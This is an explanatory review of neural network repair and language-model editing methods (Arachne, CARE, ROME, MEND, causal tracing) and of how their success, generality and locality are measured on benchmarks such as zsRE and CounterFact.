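# From neural network repair to model editing of large language models

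## What it means to repair or edit a trained network

Neural network repair and model editing are methods for correcting a trained neural network without retraining it. Network repair comes from software engineering and program verification, and is usually applied to image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Model editing comes from machine-learning research and today mostly means changing single facts in a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Its best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, write new facts into chosen layers of the model. Researchers in both fields have to define a good correction, find the weights to change, compute the change, limit its side effects and keep the network working after many corrections in a row. It is less clear how far researchers editing language models borrowed these steps from classifier repair and how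 far they rediscovered them independently.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example of repair. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable numbers, classifies a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence, and the repair corrects the label. The network is right on 93.6% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but on only 18% of the collection of difficult natural images that contains the squirrel. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the ROME method, gives an example of editing. GPT, a family of language models, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and the edit changes the answer to "Paris". Unlike the repair, this edit replaces a correct answer with a false one.

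### Weights, loss and forgetting

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A whole layer computes v′ = σ(Wv), where v is the incoming vector, W is the weight matrix and σ is the activation function.

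Suppose a node with the weights 1 and −1 receives the numbers 2 and 3. The weighted sum is −1, so ReLU returns 0. Raising the first weight to 2 makes the sum 1, and the node now returns 1. But because all inputs pass through the same weights, the change also unintentionally raises the node's output for the numbers 5 and 1 from 4 to 9. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that in most architectures a single prediction depends on all the parameters, so an update that fixes the prediction for one input can harm the predictions for others.

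Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. SqueezeNet gives "fox squirrel" a probability of at most 1%, so its loss on that photograph is at least 4.6. If it gave the correct class 99%, the loss would be 0.01. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this over a large dataset.

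Fine-tuning resumes gradient descent on a small new dataset. It takes much less computation than training from the start, but the old examples no longer contribute to the loss, and the network can lose what it learned from them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They use the term drawdown for the loss of performance on other inputs after a correction. Sinitsin and colleagues measured drawdown on a classifier with a 6.3% error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran gradient descent until the network gave one chosen image a requested label, and repeated this independently for 1,000 images. On average, a single correction changed the error rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points. Drawdown depended heavily on how they computed the change and where they applied it. The error rate changed by 19.4 points with Adam, a popular variant of gradient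 descent, and by 1.77 points with RMSProp, another variant, applied to only one part of the network.

### Inside a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Today's models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each token of the text, and every layer adds two contributions to it:

h′ = h + a + m

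The first contribution, a, comes from attention, which draws on the hidden states of other tokens (in GPT, only of the token itself and earlier ones). The second, m, comes from the MLP layer, which processes each token separately. This layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Because the layers only add to h, researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Only attention can move information between positions, so in the Space Needle prompt it must carry information from the name, near the beginning, to the end, where the answer has to appear.

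A transformer's MLP layer is a small feedforward network, so a technique for changing one weight matrix of a classifier has an obvious counterpart in a transformer.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity jumps when edits ruin a model altogether, which researchers call collapse.

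### The shared task

Both fields work on the same problem: given some inputs with wrong outputs, change the network so that these come out right and little else changes. Sinitsin and colleagues wrote it down for networks in general. An editor takes the weights θ and a requirement, and returns new weights θ′ that meet the requirement. For a classifier that should give the input x the label y\*, the requirement is

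max log p(y | x, θ′) − log p(y\* | x, θ′) ≤ 0,

where the maximum runs over all labels y. The left side reaches zero when no label is more probable than y\*. Subject to this, the editor should alter as few predictions as possible on a control set, a collection of inputs whose outputs ought to stay as they were, and it should be quick. Nothing in the definition is specific to images, and the same paper applies it to machine translation.

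Sotoudeh and Thakur also want the repaired network to be right on inputs similar to the faulty ones. Success means that an edit corrects the given inputs, generality that it also corrects similar inputs, and locality that it preserves everything else. In the squirrel example, the network should also classify other photographs of fox squirrels correctly and still recognize sea lions. In the Space Needle example, the model should also answer "Paris" when the question is reworded, while still placing Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

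Surveys of language-model editing define the task in nearly the same way. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, require that the edited model differ from the original on the edited piece of knowledge and agree with it on all others. Taken literally, this is too strict, because changing one fact can require changing others. For example, a model edited to place a tower in Paris should also place it in France.

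### The case against retraining

The obvious remedy for the squirrel is to add the photograph to the training data and retrain the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur object first that training even SqueezeNet takes days or weeks on state-of-the-art hardware. The network's owner may also no longer have the original data, because they were private medical records, were lost, or had to be deleted under privacy rules. Retraining can also change the network in arbitrary ways and introduce new errors. Fine-tuning takes less computation and doesn't need the original data, but it makes forgetting more likely. Both methods depend on settings such as step size, and other settings may work when one run fails, so one may have to try many.

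Another objection to retraining comes from *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), which introduced Arachne, a method that searches for new values for a few chosen weights. The paper argues that retraining aims at overall accuracy, so the average can improve while a particular mistake survives. This matters when some mistakes are more serious than others. A later version, titled *Arachne*, gives the example of a stop sign read as a 60 km/h speed limit, which is more dangerous than a confusion about parking.

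Their experiment supports this only in part. For each type of error, they gave both methods five misclassified images and 200 correctly classified ones. On the second most frequent confusion in CIFAR-10, retraining corrected 75% of the misclassified images on average and Arachne 44%. But Sohn and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it corrected at least one image and broke none of the 200, and by that standard Arachne succeeded in 80% of runs and retraining in 20%. Their "retraining" used only those few images, so it was fine-tuning, and they had deliberately stopped the classifiers' original training early. The result is therefore weak evidence about retraining on the full dataset. They offer repair as a complement to training, a patch to use until someone can retrain the network properly.

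The cost of retraining is an even greater concern with large language models, but cost alone does not justify changing weights, since one could leave the network alone and keep a table of corrected answers. Sinitsin and colleagues rejected this because a table misses the same object from another viewpoint, or the same sentence in other words. A language model, however, can use a corrected fact that a search system places in its prompt. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that a simple baseline of this kind outperformed all the weight-changing methods in every condition they tested. The argument for repair is therefore weaker for language models than for classifiers.

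### Whether a trained network can contain a fault

Repair implies that something is broken. In an ordinary program, the broken part is code that somebody wrote. Sohn and colleagues ask whether a trained network can be broken in the same sense, since nobody wrote its mistakes. The developers of a classifier with 97% accuracy on test images know before they release it that it will get about three in a hundred images wrong. In the first version of their paper, Sohn and colleagues contrast faults in code, which people commit, with misbehaviour in networks, which emerges from training and which everyone expects. In the later version, they concede that people also commit some faults in networks, such as choosing an unsuitable type of layer. In both versions, they leave the question open and use the word "fault" for convenience.

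Researchers who repair programs can test their tools on collections of known bugs, but no such collection of causes exists for trained networks, so Sohn and colleagues had to create faults. At first they cut training short. Later they added random noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the test outputs changed, then checked whether their method could find that weight. A naturally occurring error has no known faulty weight to check against, so localisation, the choice of which weights to change, can be judged only by whether changing them works. However, changing a weight can correct a mistake even if that weight did not cause it.

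It is even less clear what counts as a fault in a language model. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI after Jakub Pachocki has taken over the post. Training worked as intended, but the fact changed afterwards. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) questions whether a language model has a single set of beliefs. The model may instead express the beliefs of different speakers in different contexts, in which case it is unclear which speaker's beliefs an edit is supposed to change.

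### Real errors and invented ones

Network repair normally starts from inputs that the network gets wrong, found through testing or use. These inputs, with their correct outputs, become the specification for the repair. Much language-model editing starts instead from a list of statements to insert, many of them deliberately false. CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records of this kind. They used false statements because earlier tests often requested answers that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it was. If a model comes to assert something false that it used to rate as improbable, the edit must have caused the change. Meng and colleagues also describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way of maintaining them.

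Later authors have not always kept the distinction. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) cites a CounterFact item that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and describes the change as rectifying incorrect old knowledge. Zhang and colleagues do distinguish the two, calling them "amendment" and "disruption", and regard disruption as harder because false statements start with lower scores.

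However, success with invented facts does not guarantee success with real errors. Huang and colleagues checked three widely used test sets and found that the language model Llama2-7B answered 47%, 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any edit. They then built a test solely from questions that each model got wrong. A fine-tuning method that had scored nearly 100% on the older sets corrected only about 60% of Llama2-7B's errors. A few months earlier, Hase and colleagues had asked for tests of this type, with benchmarks for error correction that specify which errors they target and which models make them.

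The difference in aim only roughly matches the division between images and text. Invented targets were in use for image classifiers by 2020, when Sinitsin and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, most of them wrong. Conversely, in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repaired language models in the software engineer's sense, starting from failures they had observed. Language models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register a malicious package under the invented name. Liu and colleagues collected such names from the models' own answers and edited the models to avoid them. The rate of invented packages fell by 79.9% on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4% on new ones.

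### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- December 2018: Kauschke and Lehmann, *Towards Neural Network Patching*, on classifiers whose data change over time.
- December 2019: Sohn and colleagues, first version of Arachne.
- 2020: Sinitsin and colleagues, *Editable Neural Networks*.
- 2020: Bau and colleagues, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, on networks that produce images.
- 2020: Zhu and colleagues, *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*.
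- April 2021: Sotoudeh and Thakur, provable repair.
- July 2021: *NNrepair*, on image classifiers.
- 2021: Mitchell and colleagues, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (MEND).
- November 2021: De Cao, Aziz and Titov, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*.
- February 2022: Meng and colleagues, ROME.
- 2022: Sun and colleagues, *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (CARE).
- May 2023: Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (MEMIT).
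- 2023: Tao, Nawas and colleagues, *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*.
- October 2023: *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey that traces editing back to computer vision.
- 2023: *MQuAKE*, a test of edited facts in multi-step questions.
- January 2024: Zhang and colleagues, survey of knowledge editing.
- February 2024: *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, on longer texts from edited models.
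- June 2024: Hase and colleagues, critique of the editing problem.
- October 2024: Huang and colleagues, test on verified errors.
- 2025: Fang and colleagues, *AlphaEdit*.
- October 2025: *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*
- January 2026: *AtPatch*, repair applied to transformers.
- April 2026: *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*.
- May 2026: *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*.
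- June 2026: Ren and colleagues, on the limits of editing by changing weights.
- July 2026: Liu and colleagues, on invented package names.
- September 2026: *ALOE*, on knowledge editing.
- October 2026: *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*.
- November 2026: *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, on knowledge editing in language models.

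## How success, generality and locality are measured

Researchers in both fields measure success, generality and locality, but the names of these measures vary between papers, and one name sometimes refers to different measures. The choice of test inputs matters even more than the formulas, because a method can look harmless on one test set and destructive on another.

### Four sets of definitions

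Sinitsin and colleagues require an editor to be reliable, local and efficient. Reliability is their name for success, and efficiency means low running time and memory use. For locality, the editor should minimise

E 1[f(x, θ′) ≠ f(x, θ)], averaged over x in the control set,

where f(x, θ) is the label that the network with weights θ gives to x. The bracket counts 1 if the edit changed the label and 0 if it did not, so the average is the share of control inputs with a new label. If 30 of 1,000 control images change label, it is 0.03. Generality is missing from this list, although the same paper tests it separately.

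Sotoudeh and Thakur include it. Their four requirements are efficacy (success on all the faulty inputs), generalization, locality and efficiency.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced MEND, a set of small networks that convert the gradient for a single example into an edit. They keep the terms reliability, locality and efficiency and add generality, which means correct answers throughout the edit's "equivalence neighbourhood". For the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", this neighbourhood includes "Who is the UK PM?". They define locality through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities before the edit, p, and after it, p′:

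KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p′(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the leading answer to an unrelated question from 0.9 to 0.6, and raises its only rival from 0.1 to 0.4. The top answer is still the same, so the control-set formula gives 0, but the KL divergence is 0.23.

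Meng and colleagues compare the probabilities of only two answers on their CounterFact test set, the original correct one and the false one that the edit requests. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the requested answer is more probable than the original. The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about nearby subjects for which the original answer is still more probable.

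| | Sinitsin and colleagues | Sotoudeh and Thakur | Mitchell and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | reliability: no label beats the requested one | efficacy: accuracy on the repair set | reliability: top answer is the requested one | efficacy score: requested answer beats the original |
| Generality | not in the definition | generalization: gain in accuracy on similar inputs | generality: right answers across the equivalence neighbourhood | paraphrase score |
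| Locality | share of control inputs with a new label | drawdown: loss of accuracy on dissimilar inputs | KL divergence on random inputs | neighbourhood score |
| Cost | efficiency | efficiency | efficiency | not in the score |

Sinitsin and Mitchell use "reliability" for the same quantity that Sotoudeh and Thakur call "efficacy". ROME's efficacy score is a weaker test, because it requires only that the requested answer be more probable than the original one, and some third word may be more probable than both. Mitchell and colleagues also report edit success, which averages accuracy over the edited question and its rewordings and so combines success with generality. If each question had one rewording, an editor that corrected only the exact wording would score 50%.

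The terms can also mislead because papers define them differently. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) uses "generality" for a method's ability to edit models that were not specially trained for editing. Its "reliability" means changing a fact without affecting the rest, which combines success with locality, and its "consistency" is what others call generality.

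Researchers editing language models fairly clearly took their basic measures from Sinitsin and colleagues' paper, which had tested them mainly on image classifiers. De Cao and Mitchell both cite the paper when they set out the task, and Mitchell and colleagues adopt its three terms. Sinitsin and colleagues had also already used the KL divergence, as a penalty in training.

### Changed predictions and lost accuracy

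Papers define locality as agreement with the original network, but their results tables often report accuracy instead. Sinitsin and colleagues define locality by whether labels change, but report drawdown, the average absolute change in the error rate. Mitchell and colleagues define it by KL divergence and also report drawdown, but measure it as a fall in accuracy or a rise in perplexity.

These quantities can differ widely. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 control images, and an edit makes five of those predictions wrong while correcting five others. The error rate is still 10%, so drawdown is zero, yet at least ten predictions have changed. De Cao and colleagues therefore measure "retain accuracy", the share of other inputs on which the edited model repeats the original prediction. This is one minus Sinitsin's control-set formula. They argue that keeping predictions unchanged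 matters in production, where people may already have tested and analysed them.

Measuring agreement with the original model can detect a change that measuring accuracy misses, as one of MEND's failures shows. Mitchell and colleagues edited a small question-answering model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico. The edited model then also named him as vice president, where it had previously given a different name. Mexico has no vice president, so both answers were wrong and accuracy did not change.

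Drawdown figures are also hard to compare across papers because the formulas differ. Sotoudeh and Thakur subtract the accuracy after repair from the accuracy before it, so an improvement counts as negative drawdown. Sinitsin and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference, so improvements and losses both count as positive. De Cao and colleagues divide the loss by the original accuracy. A fall from 80% to 76% is a drawdown of 4 points by subtraction and 5% by De Cao's formula.

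Low drawdown means little unless the edit also succeeds, because an unedited network has perfect locality. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried cautious fine-tuning on difficult photographs, changing one layer, penalising large changes and stopping early. Drawdown was zero or slightly negative, but the network classified at most 28% of the repair set correctly, up from about 18%.

### Repair, generalization and drawdown sets

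Sotoudeh and Thakur evaluate the repair of a classifier with three sets of inputs. They compute the repair from a repair set, then measure generalization as the gain in accuracy on a set of similar inputs and drawdown as the loss of accuracy on a set of dissimilar ones. One of their networks, which reads handwritten digits, classifies 96.5% of clean test images correctly but only about 20% of images with artificial fog. Its repair set consists of up to 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to the same digit in fog, and the repaired network must give every image along a line the clean digit's label. The generalization set is 10,000 other digits in fog, and the drawdown set is the same 10,000 digits without fog. Repairing the last layer with 100 lines raised accuracy in fog from 19.5% to 65.5%, a generalization of 46 points, with a drawdown of 5.9 points on the clean digits.

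They could not build such a set for the difficult photographs, which include the fox squirrel. Fog is a shared cause of error, so one can ask whether a repair has dealt with fog in general. The difficult photographs share only the fact that networks tend to misclassify them, so it is unclear which others a repair should correct if it corrects the squirrel. For this experiment they cut SqueezeNet down to nine classes, which gave them 752 difficult photographs to repair and about 500 ordinary ones for measuring drawdown.

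Sinitsin and colleagues tested generality on photographs from the same collection. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the most similar image in an ordinary test set, judging similarity by the internal vectors of another image network. They edited the model on five altered copies of the photograph and checked whether it gave the new label to five altered copies of the similar image. Models edited with two versions of their method did so 86.7% and 85.9% of the time. But as they describe the test, the new label counts as correct for the similar image even if that image shows something else. Since networks tend to misread these photographs, the nearest image to a squirrel could well be a sea lion, and a high score would then partly reflect errors introduced by the edit.

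### zsRE and CounterFact

The two standard test sets for language models differ most in how they measure locality. zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, contains questions about people, places and things. De Cao and colleagues were the first to use it for editing, and they reworded the questions by back-translation, translating each into another language and back. Mitchell and colleagues added a randomly chosen unrelated question to each record. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the requested answer is 1958. The rewording is the clumsy "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", and the unrelated question is about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an event in Australia, ended.

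The requested answers differ even between papers that use the same dataset name. Mitchell and colleagues take plausible answers, many of them false, from another model's top predictions, while Meng and colleagues use the true answers.

For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues started from an existing collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates. Each record has one prompt for the edit, two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts. They chose the neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that share the original answer. In one record, the edit changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The neighbours include the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, which the edited model should still place in Ankara.

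Tests on random questions hardly detect the damage that tests on these neighbours reveal, so they make fine-tuning seem almost harmless. On zsRE, plain fine-tuning made 99.6% of the requested edits succeed in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and lowered its accuracy on unrelated questions only from 24.2% to 23.2%. Mitchell and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered another model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

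Meng and colleagues explain that the unrelated questions come from a vast space of possible facts, while damage is most likely on related subjects. The arithmetic of a gradient step shows why. As Mitchell and colleagues derive, the gradient for a single input vector u to a weight matrix is δuᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A step of size α therefore changes the output for another input vector k by

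−αδ(u · k).

The change is proportional to the dot product u · k. It is large if k points in nearly the same direction as u, and zero if the two are perpendicular. The model's vector for another institution in Ankara probably resembles its vector for Gazi University more than the vector for an Australian strike does. Real fine-tuning takes several steps over several tokens, so the formula only roughly predicts where damage will occur.

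Low starting accuracy also makes zsRE insensitive to an edit's side effects. GPT-2 XL gets three quarters of the unrelated questions wrong before any edit, and an edit can change all those wrong answers without lowering the score.

### Perfect success with damaged neighbours

Plain fine-tuning gives very different results on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL separately for each of 7,500 edits. The efficacy score was 100.0, the paraphrase score 87.9 and the neighbourhood score 40.4, compared with a neighbourhood score of 78.1 for the unedited model. After fine-tuning, the model therefore gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on about 60% of prompts about subjects the edit was not meant to change. In the Gazi University example, the model would also place most of Ankara's other institutions in Glasgow.

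They combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

S = 3 / (1/100.0 + 1/87.9 + 1/40.4) = 3 / (0.0100 + 0.0114 + 0.0248) ≈ 65.

An ordinary average would be 76.1. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lowest score, so a method cannot make up for poor locality with perfect success. If fine-tuning had also achieved a perfect paraphrase score, S would have risen only to 67. ROME's S was 89.2.

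With the larger GPT-J, which has six billion weights, fine-tuning again had an efficacy score of 100.0, and its paraphrase score rose to 96.6. But the neighbourhood score was only 10.3. The combined score was 25.5, barely higher than the 23.6 of the unedited GPT-J, which had learned none of the requested facts.

A combined score also hides which measure was poor. When Meng and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could move each weight of GPT-2 XL, the combined score was 66.9, almost the same as without the limit. The neighbourhood score rose to 70.3 because the edit changed fewer facts it should have left alone, but the paraphrase score fell to 48.7 because the edit often failed when the prompt was reworded.

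Neighbourhood prompts also miss some damage. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. After an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, for instance, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". On GPT-J edited with ROME, the neighbourhood score fell from 79% on the ordinary prompts to 33% on the extended ones. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, so part of the drop comes from having the false statement in the prompt, and the edit accounts for most of the rest.

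Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also computed the KL divergence on neighbourhood prompts, because CounterFact's scores compare only two answers. After they edited a smaller model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre also made words such as "Vatican" more probable, which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" does not detect. In GPT-J edited with ROME, the divergence was about five times as high on the extended prompts as on the ordinary ones.

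### Where similar ends and unrelated begins

All these measures depend on someone deciding which outputs should change. In the digit experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur treat foggy digits as similar to the repair set and clean digits as dissimilar. But every line in the repair set runs from a clean digit to a foggy one, so the clean test images resemble one end of the lines as closely as the foggy test images resemble the other. Drawdown on the clean images is probably lower than it would be on images that don't resemble the repair set at all. The boundary between clean and foggy digits is also arbitrary.

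The boundary is clearer when a written rule defines it. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network, using a safety property that permits only two of the network's five possible instructions in a given range of situations. The generalization set contained 5,466 further situations in which the network violated the property, and the drawdown set contained 5,466 in which it already behaved correctly.

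Facts about the world rarely have such a rule. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a model edited to make Boris Johnson prime minister should also stop describing him as a private citizen. Rewording the original question doesn't test this. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* measures such consequences separately, under the name portability. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead includes them in generality, so a model's generality score can fall just because the definition is different. Researchers have since built separate tests with multi-step questions, negations and free text.

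Similarity of wording or meaning is not enough to determine which answers an edit should change. Mitchell and colleagues edited a model to name Opel as the maker of the Astra. The edited model still attributed the Mustang to Ford, but it now attributed the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. They concluded that the random questions used to train MEND for locality were too easy. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* describes how researchers working on SERAC, a later method that stores edits outside the model, chose questions close in meaning to the edited one as examples whose outputs should not change. Sinitsin and colleagues had instead used similarity between images to find examples whose outputs should change. The survey mistakenly describes CounterFact's related subjects as a test of generality, although Meng and colleagues use them to test locality.

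Some questions are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside an edit's scope. A new British prime minister usually appoints a new cabinet, so the edit about Johnson casts doubt on the old answer about the foreign secretary without supplying a new one. A locality test would still count the old name as correct. *EVEDIT* (2024) trains models to answer "I don't know" when an edit leaves a question undecidable. This improved results on those questions, but the edited models still fell well short of a satisfactory boundary.

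## Finding which weights to change

Once researchers know what a correction should do, they have to choose which weights to change. Searching for new values for all the weights would take too long even for a small classifier, and each additional change can alter the model's output on other inputs. The first repair methods for classifiers therefore located the weights to change before modifying them, much as programmers locate a bug before fixing it. Researchers editing language models arrived at localisation separately, through experiments on how models recall facts.

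### Gradients and activations in Arachne

Sohn and colleagues limit Arachne to the weights that lead into a classifier's output layer. In their CIFAR-10 classifier, 4,096 nodes feed ten output nodes, so Arachne starts with 40,960 weights. It ranks them by the gradient of the loss on the misclassified images. For the weight wᵢⱼ, which connects node i to output node j, the gradient is

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oⱼ) · (∂oⱼ/∂wᵢⱼ),

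where L is the loss and oⱼ is the output of node j. Arachne keeps the top 20 weights if there is one misclassified image, and the top 100 if there are five.

For each of these weights, it also computes the forward impact, oᵢwᵢⱼ, which is the activation of node i multiplied by the weight. This is the amount the connection adds to the sum at the output node. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a node with an activation of 2 has a forward impact of 1. Sohn and colleagues keep the two scores separate because the weight with the most influence on the output is not necessarily responsible for the mistake.

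Arachne finally selects the Pareto front, the weights that no other weight beats on both gradient and forward impact. Suppose four weights have gradients of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and forward impacts of 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. Arachne discards the third weight because the second has both a larger gradient and a larger impact. A search algorithm then looks for better values for the other three.

To test the localisation, Sohn and colleagues used three deliberately under-trained classifiers, for clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. In each of 30 runs, Arachne tried to correct one misclassified image without causing an error on any of 200 correctly classified ones. With full localisation, it succeeded in 63% of runs on traffic signs, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on clothing. With the gradient alone, it succeeded in 27% on traffic signs and 20% on CIFAR-10. With randomly chosen weights, it never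 succeeded. Using the gradient alone left overall accuracy very slightly higher than full localisation did, at 85.06% compared with 85.03% on the CIFAR-10 training images.

These figures may overstate the benefit of choosing weights well. The gradient-only and random versions adjusted as many weights as there were misclassified images, which was one in this experiment. The Pareto front can contain several, so part of Arachne's advantage may come from adjusting more weights.

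A later experiment gives better evidence that Arachne does not select weights arbitrarily. Sohn and colleagues ran it 30 times on the most frequent CIFAR-10 confusion, cats classified as dogs, with five images in each run. It selected 5.4 weights per run on average, but only 86 different weights in all. When the five images showed unrelated mistakes, it selected 5.6 weights per run and 145 different weights in all. Arachne therefore tends to select the same weights for images with the same kind of mistake, although this does not prove that those weights cause the mistake.

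### Causal attribution and activation patterns

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, object that gradients reflect only statistical correlation. (A gradient does measure the effect of a change, but only of a very small one.) Their method, CARE, instead sets a hidden neuron x to a fixed value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

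E[y | do(x = β)].

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a network give a label chosen by an attacker. In a network with a backdoor, y is the network's score for that label. CARE repeats the calculation for every neuron in the hidden layers and passes the 10% with the highest results to a search algorithm. One of the test networks predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. CARE selected 13 of its 139 neurons, and changing their weights reduced the gap between men's and women's probability of a favourable prediction from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

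*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) compares failing inputs with inputs that the network gets right. It works on one layer at a time, either the output layer or one before it. In an inner layer, it first identifies which neurons are usually on (above zero) and which are usually off when the network correctly recognises a class. It treats a neuron as suspicious if, for example, the neuron is off for correct examples of class 0 but on for a misclassified example. NNrepair then scores each weight leading into that neuron by taking the average absolute value of activation times weight over the failing inputs and subtracting the same average over the passing inputs. The absolute value of activation times weight is Arachne's forward impact without its sign, but the subtraction filters out connections that are equally active when the network is right. In the output layer, NNrepair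 treats the neuron of the correct class as suspicious and scores its incoming weights in the same way.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether CARE's localisation was worth the effort. They ran the same search on neurons chosen by causal attribution, on the same number chosen by gradient or at random, and on all the weights. The table gives averages over six fairness repairs, three backdoor removals and three repairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The improvement is the share of the unwanted behaviour that the repair removed.

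| Weights chosen by | Fairness: improvement | Fairness: accuracy lost (points) | Backdoors: improvement | Collision avoidance: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 62% | 1.5 | 99% | 99.8% |
| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 | 27% | 36% |
| Random choice | 74% | 11.8 | 6% | 24% |
| No selection | 68% | 20.1 | 36% | 74% |

Whether the backdoor repair worked at all depended on which neurons were changed. For fairness, changing random neurons gave a larger improvement than changing the ones CARE selected, but localisation helped preserve accuracy. A network can become fairer just by becoming worse at its task, so the fairness improvement alone is a poor guide to how well localisation worked.

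Causal attribution is also slow, taking between 38% and 80% of the total repair time on the fairness tasks. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) identifies this slowness as a drawback and proposes looking for faulty paths through a network. It also describes BIRDNN, which picks neurons by how differently they behave on correct and incorrect examples. Other researchers extended the causal approach. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), a review, lists CARE alongside CCBR, a method based on what the output would have been if a neuron had behaved differently.

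### Causal tracing

In a language model, Meng and colleagues wanted to find the hidden states that carry a fact from the subject's name to the answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model receives the normal prompt, and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens of "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of such vectors, so the model usually loses the answer.
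3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The indirect effect of a hidden state h on the answer o is the probability that restoring it recovers:

IE(h) = P(o | corrupted, with clean h) − P(o | corrupted).

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.3, that state has an indirect effect of 0.2. The total effect is the full drop caused by the noise, here 0.8. Repeating this restoration for every token and layer maps where the information needed for the answer is present.

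Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, but not at this earlier position. Restoring only the contributions of MLP layers at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

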